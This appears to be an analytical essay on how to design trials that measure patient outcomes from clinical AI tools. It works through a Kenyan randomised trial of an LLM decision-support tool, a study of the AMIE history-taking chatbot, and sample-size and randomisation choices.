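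Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Among patients whose drugs the reviewers thought inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Patients given an unnecessary antibiotic may feel well looked after. A tool that reduces such prescriptions could therefore improve care and also lead more patients to visit another clinic.

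The averages leave out the details of two deaths that Korom and colleagues judged potentially preventable. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The tool had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. It had recommended giving oxygen, but alerts did not always appear in the early weeks, when this visit took place, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. No one can know whether either patient would have lived if the clinician had followed the alerts.

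### The trial that counted treatment failures

The randomised trial began in the same network on 22 April 2025, four days after that comparison ended. This time research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and they lost touch with only 90. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event, also without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

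The care recorded in the notes improved again. Among 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or at detecting high blood pressure.

Antibiotics cost $3.71 per patient in the group with the tool and $3.85 in the group without it, an adjusted saving of 15 cents. The model cost 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have switched to cheaper antibiotics. They decided to compare antibiotic costs after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool, so a later study would need to confirm the saving.

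Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, where a value below 1 favours the tool. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues convert this to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more.

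Even if the tool works, the earlier error rates suggest that its effect on failures might be small. Reviewers had found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed in only 2% of the trial's patients. Even if every failure came from such an error, about 27 in 28 errors did no harm that a 14-day follow-up could detect. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or two to three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That is much smaller than the halving the team had planned the trial to detect.

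This calculation treats all errors as equally dangerous. A tool that was especially good at catching dangerous errors could do more, and Korom and colleagues found a larger reduction in treatment errors (18%) in visits where the tool they studied had raised a red alert.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial ran in the same clinics, so many of its clinicians had probably used AI Consult until the week before, and some of them would have been randomly assigned to the control group. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts before seeing one. If that habit lasted, the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had already learned something from it. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, though they mention that clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could have shared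 ideas.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio is in the tool's favour. The unadjusted odds ratio, calculated from the counts, is 1.08. Adjustment usually changes a randomised trial's result only a little, because randomisation makes the groups similar, but here it reversed the direction.

This is probably because the researchers randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients. Each clinician's patients came from the clinics where he or she worked, and the two groups ended up with very different mixtures of clinics.

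| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Mathare North | 92 | 303 |
| Embakasi | 238 | 245 |
| Lang'ata | 221 | 64 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |

The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it. Across all 16 clinics, 38% of the patients in one group would have to change clinics for both groups to have the same mix of clinics. In the earlier comparison, Penda had divided the clinicians within each clinic between the two groups because its clinics serve different populations. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, but don't mention doing so within each clinic.

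An example with real patient numbers but invented failure rates shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose patients at Zimmerman are sicker than those at Pipeline, and the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 4.0% of 401 | 3.2% of 1,088 |
| Pipeline | 1.0% of 585 | 0.8% of 90 |
| Both clinics together | 2.2% of 986 | 3.0% of 1,178 |

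The tool lowers the treatment failure rate at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within the same clinic would show the benefit.

This may have happened in Kenya, but the article's text and main tables don't give failure rates by clinic. The mixture of clinics alone could turn an odds ratio of 0.77 into 1.08 only if the failure rate were about two percentage points higher in clinics with a surplus of patients in the tool group than in clinics with a surplus in the other group. That difference is as large as the trial's average failure rate.

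Individual clinicians may account for some of the difference. A few busy clinicians with many failures have a large effect on the raw rate. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinicians and gives each of the busiest ones less influence.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits the explanation. This agreement is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model estimated all the clinics together and pulled each estimate towards the common average.

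The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because it compares more similar groups and comes from the kind of analysis the trial's design requires. But it depends on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The trial provides only weak evidence that the tool lowered the failure rate, and no good evidence that it raised it.

A smaller problem is that Agweyu and colleagues call the trial's main analysis intention-to-treat, but leave out 254 visits that broke the protocol, for example because a clinician from the other group had seen the patient. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group that chance assigned, whatever happened later, because dropping people can undo the balance that randomisation created. The exclusions also contradict their methods, where they say they kept such visits.

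The omission probably changed the result little. It removed 130 visits from the tool group and 124 from the other, which would add about five failures in total at a 2% failure rate. The article also reports a per-protocol analysis, which deliberately excludes visits that breached the protocol, and finds the same odds ratio of 0.77. But because of the omission, that analysis leaves out only 33 more visits than the main one, so the two results could hardly have differed and their agreement gives no reassurance.

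The patients the researchers couldn't reach were less evenly divided, with 61 in the tool group and 29 in the other. If a tenth of them had a treatment failure, the tool group would have six more failures and the other group three more. That wouldn't change the conclusion either, but there were so few failures in total that each one noticeably affects the comparison.

### A chatbot that takes the history

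AI Consult reads what a clinician has typed, so it can flag a gap in the notes but can't question the patient. Google has tested a chatbot that questions patients, called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which runs on its Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts and uses it to choose its next question. A design like this might have helped Bean's participants, who often left out important symptoms.

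Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. The patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit, and it listed conditions they might discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

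A supervising physician watched each chat live and could stop it on any of four grounds, including a risk of harm. None of the 100 completed chats had to be stopped, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. Supervisors interjected three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of chats that supervisors corrected or added to at up to six. Supervisors also spoke with every patient afterwards to clear up mistakes, so the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without them.

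Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three internists worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55.

These figures probably overstate AMIE's accuracy a little. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the "final diagnosis" was the judgement of a doctor who had been able to read AMIE's list beforehand. If an undecided doctor saw sinusitis on the list and recorded it, AMIE would have been scored as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

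Physicians who didn't know which were which rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had examined their patients, which AMIE couldn't do, and also had AMIE's transcripts. The ratings therefore don't show how either would have done alone.

The patients were also a selected group. They had one complaint, spoke English, used the clinic's online portal and owned a computer, and staff had already decided that they didn't need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint. The clinic's staff should have sent the woman with the sudden headache to hospital before she reached AMIE.

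Every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's publication for Google and is one of its leaders. The suggestion that AI could improve these relationships rests partly on what doctors and patients said. Live Well News reports that doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits. But patients who have just described their symptoms in writing may be better prepared regardless of who or what asked the questions. A comparison with a paper questionnaire could separate the effect of AMIE from the effect of writing symptoms down.

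The feasibility study showed that most patients who start such a conversation finish it (100 of 114 did) and that a clinic can fit it in before a visit. It did not show whether doctors then reach better diagnoses or whether patients recover sooner.

### Trials that measured symptoms or disease control

Some trials of chatbots have found clear effects on patients' symptoms. In a trial published in NEJM AI in 2025, Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder four weeks' access to Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on examples of therapy. The others went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, the average score on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 without it.

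Therabot was built for therapy, so the result is weak evidence about people with depression who confide in an ordinary chatbot. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models, only seven of them prospective. The rest used vignettes, simulations or old records. Even for screening, the most studied task, their estimate that GPT-4 detects 83% of cases has a confidence interval from 38% to 97%.

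Symptom scores are easier to change than treatment failure in a general clinic, largely because of who takes part. Everyone in the depression group had symptoms that could improve. In the Kenyan trial, treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without the tool, so the tool could prevent failure only in the remaining 2%.

Patients also use Therabot directly, while AI Consult can affect them only through a clinician. Therabot's users spent an average of about six hours with it.

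An effect on a score is also easier to measure precisely. In a group of 100 people with depression, all 100 have a score, and the results capture a fall of three points as well as a full recovery. In a group of 100 Kenyan patients, about two have a treatment failure, and the other 98 are recorded the same way even if some of them felt better days earlier.

Part of the 3.5-point difference could come from the study's design. Participants rated their own mood and knew whether they had the chatbot, and people on a waiting list may feel disappointed or put off seeking other help. Comparing the chatbot with another activity of similar length, such as a self-help programme, would be a harder test.

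Expectations have less influence on laboratory values. In 2023, Nayak and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open on a trial of 32 people with type 2 diabetes who needed to adjust their insulin. Half had a voice assistant at home that told them how to change the dose, following rules a clinician had set. After eight weeks, 13 of these 16 had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 who received standard care. The assistant was not a large language model, so the trial doesn't show how well one would do the job. It does show that 32 patients can be enough to detect a benefit when they all have the same poorly controlled condition, the tool acts directly on that condition, and the effect is large.

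Blood sugar is a well-supported surrogate outcome, since controlling it over the long term reduces damage to the eyes and kidneys. A tool like AI Consult has no comparable surrogate, because its users may see a child with a cough, a man with a rash and a woman with high blood pressure, one after another. Agweyu and colleagues say the right main outcome for such a general tool is an open question.

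## Designing a study that can detect a change in patient outcomes

A trial of a general medical tool needs an outcome that matters to patients and occurs often enough to measure. Treatment failure was too rare in the Kenyan trial to show whether the tool brought a modest benefit. Early design choices largely determine how big the next trial must be.

### The question and the comparison

A trial question should name the patients, the users of the tool, what they would use otherwise, and what might change by when. The Kenyan team published its question in March 2025, a month before the first patient enrolled. According to *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary by PATH, a global health organisation involved in the trial, the researchers wanted to know whether the tool would reduce the number of patients who returned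 with unresolved problems or needed emergency care. Publishing the question before enrolment stops a team from choosing whichever outcome looks best once the results are in.

Choosing what to compare the tool with is harder than it used to be. Clinicians in the Kenyan control group used the same record system with the tool switched off, plus their usual reference sources. In many clinics those sources now include a chatbot on the clinician's phone, so a trial there would compare the built-in tool with clinicians' own use of chatbots, and would probably find a smaller difference. That is still the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool. Banning chatbots in the control group would give a comparison that few hospitals still need. Whether or not they ban chatbots, researchers should ask the control group what it used.

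The team also has to decide how strongly to encourage clinicians to follow the tool's advice. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial could ignore the advice and weren't rewarded for following it, so Agweyu and colleagues measured the effect of having the tool available in routine care. That is the effect for a clinic that only installs the tool. If a clinic would also coach its staff, as Penda did before the Kenyan trial, its trial should include coaching.

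### When a process measure can stand in for a patient outcome

Process measures are tempting because studies that use them need far fewer patients. *Evaluating policy and service interventions* (Lilford, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared studies that count a clinical error with studies that count the harm it can cause. Even if the error causes every case of the harm, a study that counts harm needs about four times as many patients. If the error causes only a quarter of the cases, it needs more than 200 times as many.

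A heart drug trial shows the danger of relying on a surrogate measure instead of patient outcomes. After a heart attack, patients who have extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the beats seemed a sensible way to prevent these deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then gave them either the drug or a placebo, so the drug was already known to improve the surrogate in the patients who received it.

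Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it, and the drugs caused deaths in another way. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar failure in severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drug 546C88 brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

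Evidence supports using other surrogates, such as blood pressure. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so patients don't notice a benefit from lowering it, but randomised trials have shown that doing so prevents strokes and heart attacks. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that trials of new blood pressure drugs therefore need only show that the drugs lower blood pressure.

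A process measure can similarly replace a patient outcome if randomised trials have already shown that changing the process changes the outcome, as they have for giving clot-dissolving drugs promptly after some strokes. The share of eligible stroke patients treated in time would therefore be a sound main outcome for an alert that only speeds up treatment. The share of notes rated complete would not be a sound main outcome, because no trial has shown that fuller notes make patients healthier. Lilford and colleagues say that if nobody has established such a link, researchers should confirm it first.

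The tool should also have no other important way of affecting patients. This condition is easy to overlook with software because it has no chemical side effects. An alert that improves history-taking might do so by taking time from the physical examination. It might also teach clinicians to write whatever avoids an alert.

The voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses met both conditions, but a tool that comments on everything can't. Lilford and colleagues treat patient outcomes as the default measure for interventions with diffuse effects like these. A patient may benefit from one piece of advice and be harmed by another, and the outcome reflects the net effect.

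Trials of older decision-support software, such as pop-up warnings about drug allergies, give a realistic idea of how much patient outcomes change when more patients receive recommended care. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. The software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, typically from about 39% to 45%. Thirty of the trials also reported clinical endpoints such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding, readmission or death. Their median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better.

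The two figures come from different sets of trials, so their ratio of about 20 to 1 is only a rough guide. An earlier review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, also found improvement more often in the process of care (25 of the 48 trials that measured it) than in patient outcomes (11 of 36), and most of those outcomes were surrogates.

Language models may do better than the old alerts, since they can read free text and respond to the individual case. But a planner should assume results like the old ones unless there is a reason to expect more. Kwan and colleagues also found that improvements were 3.7 points larger in small trials than in big ones, which suggests that some small trials with disappointing results were never published. The true average may therefore be lower than 5.8 points.

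Their review is also useful for deciding what to build before the trial starts. Systems that made clinicians record a reason for declining the advice improved care by 4.8 points more than systems that didn't. Systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action in the same window improved it by 4.4 points more than those without that feature. Both features are easy to add, but nobody randomised them, so other differences between the trials may explain the gaps.

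### Whom to randomise

The team then decides whether chance should allocate patients, clinicians or whole clinics.

| Unit | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Chatbots that patients use; software that works on one image or document at a time | Clinicians may carry what they learn from the tool into visits without it |
| Clinicians | Advice that appears during visits | Patients of one clinician resemble each other; colleagues talk |
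| Clinics | Tools that change how a whole team works | Few units, so chance can leave the groups very different |
| Clinics switching over in steps | A tool that the organisation will introduce anyway | Outcomes also change with the season and over time |

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians because one clinician couldn't realistically alternate between having the tool and not having it without learning from it. If clinicians did alternate, and carried a fifth of the benefit into their visits without the tool, the difference between the groups would shrink to 80% of the true effect. The number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so the trial would need 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many. The extra patients would restore the chance of detecting a difference, but the trial would still underestimate its size.

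Randomising clinicians also requires a larger trial. Patients of the same clinician share that clinician's habits and neighbourhood, so a second patient adds less information than a patient of somebody else. The trial must grow by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those patients are. The Kenyan team assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.0056. A design effect of 1.5 enlarges a trial about as much as a fifth of the benefit leaking to the control group. Researchers who expect less leakage than that should randomise patients.

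Randomising whole clinics makes the problem worse, because with 600 patients per clinic the design effect is 2.8 even when *ρ* is only 0.003. Sixteen clinics would also be too few for randomisation to reliably balance the study groups. Researchers who randomise clinicians should do so separately within each clinic, which would have prevented the uneven mix of clinics that made the Kenyan result hard to interpret.

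In a stepped wedge trial, the design used by one of the scribe trials, whole clinics can switch to the tool in random order. *Evaluating service delivery interventions to enhance patient safety* notes that designs with measurements before and after the change are less affected by similarity between patients at the same site than designs that measure only afterwards. A stepped wedge suits an organisation that has already decided to buy the tool. But later months contain more visits with the tool, so a mild flu season at the end could look like a benefit of the tool, and the analysis has to adjust for calendar time.

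The analysis has to account for the unit of allocation. Of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues included, 113 allocated clinicians or groups of clinicians, and 18 of those analysed patients as if they were independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

### Blinding, follow-up and harms

A trial can blind patients, the people who phone them and the experts who judge what happened, but not clinicians, who can see whether advice appears on their screens. The Kenyan trial blinded all three groups, and had two physicians review each event and a third settle disagreements. Blinding the experts matters because some events, such as a missed diagnosis, are judgement calls. Experts should preferably judge from the patient's account and later records rather than the note of the first visit, because the tool makes notes longer and a reader might guess the group from the length.

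Even a blinded judge can't always tell whether an event reflects good or bad care. If the tool reminds clinicians to tell parents to bring a child back when a fever persists, more children will come back with unresolved symptoms, and the trial will count those visits as failures even though the advice was good. Emergency referral has the same problem, since the tool should lead clinicians to send the woman with the sudden headache to hospital. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking every patient how they feel on a fixed day, whether or not they returned, and by reporting each component of a combined outcome separately.

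The length of follow-up should depend on the illness. Two weeks is reasonable for a fever or a cough but useless for high blood pressure. Longer follow-up also picks up illnesses unrelated to the visit, which dilute the effect. Losing patients to follow-up does more damage when the outcome is rare. The Kenyan team kept its losses small by making daily repeat calls to patients it hadn't reached.

An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial. The Kenyan trial's board made its first check after 1,000 patients. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, and the reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But even with no harm attributed to the tool in 4,693 visits, the true rate could still be about 3 in 4,693, or 1 in 1,560. An earlier safety review by Agweyu and colleagues counted 78,366 visits to the same clinics in three months. At that pace, a rate of 1 in 1,560 would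 mean about 200 serious harms a year. The trial's investigators themselves say that finding no difference in rare events doesn't show equal safety. A better plan would set in advance how much extra harm is unacceptable.

Researchers should also sample visits in which the tool raised no concern. Experts in the Kenyan trial checked 1,000 red alerts and found 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe, but a dangerous omission may produce no alert. Clinicians who rely on the tool for a year might also get worse at working without it. A team could test this at the end of the study by switching the tool off for a randomly chosen half of its users and reviewing their decisions.

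### How many patients it takes

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of patients per group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the tool has the assumed effect.

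The Kenyan team hoped to cut failures from 2% to 1%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,315 patients per group. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 raises this to 3,473, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for losing a tenth of the patients raises it to 3,859. Two groups therefore need about 7,700 patients, and the team planned for 9,000. A study would need many more patients to detect a smaller effect.

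| Fall in treatment failure | Relative reduction | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 50% | 7,700 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 25% | 36,000 |
| 2% to 1.65% | 17.5% | 76,500 |
| 2% to 1.75% | 12.5% | 154,000 |

Halving the expected effect more than quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so a team should estimate the likely effect from evidence before choosing a trial size. The earlier safety review allows a rough estimate. The tool reduced a risk in 118 of 1,469 visits, and its harmful advice reached the final notes in 67, for a net gain of 51 visits, or 3.5%. If one in ten of these 51 visits would otherwise have ended in treatment failure, the tool would lower the failure rate by 0.35 percentage points, from 2% to 1.65%, and the trial would need about 76,500 patients.

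The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the number of patients needed depends heavily on it. The study would need about 18,000 patients if the figure were one in five, and more than 300,000 if it were one in twenty. One in ten is probably optimistic. Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the 1,469 initial notes (37%). If a tenth of those concerns had led to treatment failure, treatment would have failed for 3.7% of all patients for this reason alone, but it failed for only 2% for any reason in the trial. So at most about one concern in 19 can have led to treatment failure, and at that rate the study would need roughly 280,000 patients. The rate would be higher for a tool that mainly caught the dangerous errors, but nobody has shown that this one does.

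If the fall to 1.65% is real, a trial the size of the Kenyan one had only about an 18% chance of detecting it. The Kenyan result's lack of statistical significance is therefore very weak evidence against a benefit of that size. Agweyu and colleagues report later simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the people responsible for the trial decided not to extend it.

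Enrolling more patients from the same clinicians would not have been enough. With a *ρ* of 0.0056, even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician gives only as much information as 178 unrelated patients. The smallest fall that a study with a hundred clinicians could reliably detect is from 2% to about 1.45%, however many patients they saw. Detecting a fall to 1.65% takes about 850 clinicians with 90 patients each, or 500 clinicians with about 210 patients each.

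### Ways to reach such numbers

The easiest way to make the trial smaller is to choose a more frequent outcome. If the outcome occurs in 20% of patients and the tool again prevents 17.5% of cases, the trial needs about 6,400 patients instead of 76,500. Still being too ill for work or school on day 3 might be that common. But frequent outcomes tend to be milder and depend less on what the clinician did, so the tool may prevent a smaller share of them.

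Enrolling higher-risk patients makes the outcome more frequent without changing which outcome is measured. In a group with a 10% failure rate, detecting the same relative reduction takes about 14,000 patients. The Kenyan trial enrolled mostly low-risk people. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients it analysed were over 55, and it excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival. Researchers should select patients using facts fixed before the tool gives any output, such as age, temperature or the main complaint. Selecting visits with a red alert can bias the comparison, even though it looks more efficient, because clinicians who have the tool learn to avoid red alerts.

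A trial with a continuous outcome, like the symptom scores in the Therabot trial, also needs fewer patients. Suppose patients report how many days they took to recover, and the tool shortens recovery by a tenth of a standard deviation. With the same allowances for clustering and losses, about 5,200 patients are enough to detect this. If recovery times have a standard deviation of four days, the tool shortens recovery by about ten hours. The team then has to decide, preferably with patients, whether that improvement is worthwhile.

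Routine records can supply data on deaths, admissions and return visits at almost no cost per patient. The clinics in the Kenyan network see enough patients in about three months to fill a trial of 76,500. But records miss patients who go to another clinic, and few include how patients feel, so most trials will still need to phone some patients.

Those calls are manageable. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 1,046 recorded calls from a Chinese heart trial, with a median length of 147 seconds. Two such calls to each of 76,500 patients would take about 6,200 hours, not counting unanswered calls. Reading and classifying the answers is slower, so the researchers trained a small language model to do it from transcripts. The model agreed with human experts on 93.7% of classifications overall and 99.8%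 for death, but only 82.7% for admission to hospital. It sometimes counted an operation from before the trial as a new one, and it once recorded a death because the speech software had misheard a word as "dead".

Such errors matter more when the outcome is rare. The model detected 88.9% of admissions and wrongly flagged about 8.7% of people who had not been admitted. If 2% of patients are admitted, only about one flag in six will be correct. Unchecked false alarms add to both groups' totals and make the difference between them harder to detect. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would raise the number of patients needed from 76,500 to about 119,000. It makes sense to use the model as a filter, with people checking the roughly 7,900 patients it flags instead of all 76,500. Researchers also need to confirm that the model errs equally often in both groups, as it did in the Chinese trial, where agreement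 was 93.4% in one group and 93.9% in the other.

Several organisations could agree on the same outcome, comparison and follow-up before they start, and then pool their trials. Eight trials the size of the Kenyan one would reach 76,500, and each could use clinicians from a different network, which would also solve the shortage of clinicians. Pooling trials without this prior agreement works badly, and the review found only two or three comparable trials for each outcome. Pooled trials would probably use different models, so the result would apply to a kind of tool rather than one product.

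A Swedish breast screening trial shows that trials of this size are possible. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening with AI. The AI, which is not a language model, selected the images that needed a second reader and helped in the search for cancers. Randomising individual women worked because the software handles one examination at a time. Enrolment took only 20 months because the women were coming for screening anyway.

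The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer found between screening rounds after screening missed it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That is only about 175 cancers among 106,000 women. Proving that AI reduces interval cancers by 12% would take about 1.2 million women. The researchers used a non-inferiority design, which asks the easier question of whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The upper confidence limit of 1.18 was just below the allowed ratio of 1.20.

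The trial's results also follow the same pattern as those of the older software. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of the cancers and standard screening found 73.8%, a statistically significant difference, but the fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. Interval cancer is also only an indirect measure of the outcome that matters most, death from breast cancer.

Non-inferiority trials suit tools whose main purpose is to save work, such as scribes, but these trials can still be large. Ruling out a rise in treatment failure from 2% to 2.4% takes about 64,000 patients, assuming the tool doesn't change the failure rate.

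### Planning for updates, and reporting them

The Kenyan investigators call their result a "temporal benchmark" for one version of one model. McKinney and colleagues recommend locking the model version for an evaluation, which makes the result easy to interpret. But the supplier may withdraw that version before the results appear, so the trial's findings would apply to a tool that is no longer available.

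A team can instead test the tool and its update procedure together. The protocol would specify who may approve a new version and which tests it must pass first, such as a rubric-graded set of the clinic's own questions and a replay of past cases in which the tool gave harmful advice. The control group continues throughout, so the team can compare each version's patients with control patients treated in the same weeks. The main analysis combines all versions, because no single version will have enough patients, and a secondary analysis checks whether the effect changes after each update.

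When a newer model replaces the one tested, the team can run it on notes stored from the trial and have clinicians compare its advice with the original. If the advice differs materially in only 5% of visits, the trial's result probably still applies, but if it differs in half of them, the team needs new evidence. This comparison can't replace a new trial because it can't show how clinicians would have changed their notes in response to the newer model.

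Whatever the plan, readers need to know what happened. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, present CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. A planner should read it before the trial, since nobody can report what nobody recorded. Turned into questions for a trial of a language model, its main demands are:

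- Who should use the tool, and at what point in the patient's care?
- Which version did they use, did it change during the trial, and why?
- What text did the model receive, and what happened when that text was poor or missing?
- What training did users have?
- What did the tool show them, and how did that enter their decisions?
- Which failures did the researchers look for, how, and what did they find?
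- Can anyone else get access to the tool or its code?

Liu and colleagues define a performance error as any instance in which the AI does not perform as expected, so investigators have to specify what counts as an error. For a language model, errors could include fabrications, dangerous omissions, empty replies and replies that arrive after the patient has left.

The checklist dates from before ChatGPT, and parts of it fit language models badly. The items on input quality make more sense for a blurred scan than for a two-word note, and Ko and colleagues found that no trial of generative AI had fully reported them. Ko and colleagues also list details missing from the checklist that can change a model's answers: its standing instructions, its settings, and whether people reached it through a chat window or a programming interface. The Kenyan report gives most of these, including the GPT-4o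 release, the randomness setting (0.1) and the maximum length of a reply. *CONSORT 2025 Statement* describes an updated 30-item version of the parent checklist with a new section on open science, so a new trial should follow that and add the AI items.

### Whether outcome trials are worth the trouble

A valid objection to such trials is that newer models appear before the results are published. The last woman joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancer came out in January 2026. By the time the Kenyan trial was published, developers had released several better models than the one it tested. A disappointing result for an old model is poor evidence about a much better one.

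Much of the delay is avoidable, though. The Swedish study needed two of its three years for follow-up to detect interval cancers, but the Kenyan team enrolled everybody in 12 weeks and followed them for two more weeks. Publication took another 11 months. A team that prepared its analysis in advance and posted the results immediately could report on a short illness within six months. Findings about people's behavior go out of date most slowly. In the earlier review, clinicians left most of the tool's helpful advice unused, and a more knowledgeable model would not by itself have changed that.

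Another objection to requiring outcome trials is that nobody ran them for textbooks or the reference works doctors use every day. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that a doctor opens to check a dose. If its answers match guidelines based on trials of the treatments, the remaining doubts are about accuracy and how doctors use the answers, and graded questions and user experiments can address both.

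Unlike a textbook, AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, wrote new text at every visit and opened a window that the clinician had to close. A textbook never interrupts, and because every reader sees the same page, an error can be found and corrected once. In the earlier review, clinicians took up more than half of the harmful advice. AI Consult most resembles older decision-support software, which researchers tested in more than a hundred trials. The results were modest, which enthusiasts had not expected. The more a tool acts without being asked, the more evidence it should need.

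Lilford and colleagues make a better argument against insisting on outcome trials. They imagine a hospital computer system that costs £200 per admission and saves two lives per 1,000 admissions, with five healthy years gained per life. That is £20,000 per healthy year, which the body that advises the English health service on value would usually accept. But if 10% of patients die without the system, a trial would need about 700,000 patients to detect the benefit. When a worthwhile improvement is too small for a trial to detect, they would rely on theory, earlier studies, and whether staff use the system and care improves.

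The Kenyan tool may be such a case. At 4 cents per patient for the model, preventing 3.5 failures per 1,000 patients would cost about $11 each, before development and maintenance. That would be worth paying if the tool does prevent failures, but CAST is a reason not to assume that it does. A trial too small to prove a modest benefit can still limit the possible harm. The Kenyan estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. On that evidence, it is reasonable to keep a cheap tool running while more data accumulates, but not to buy an expensive one.

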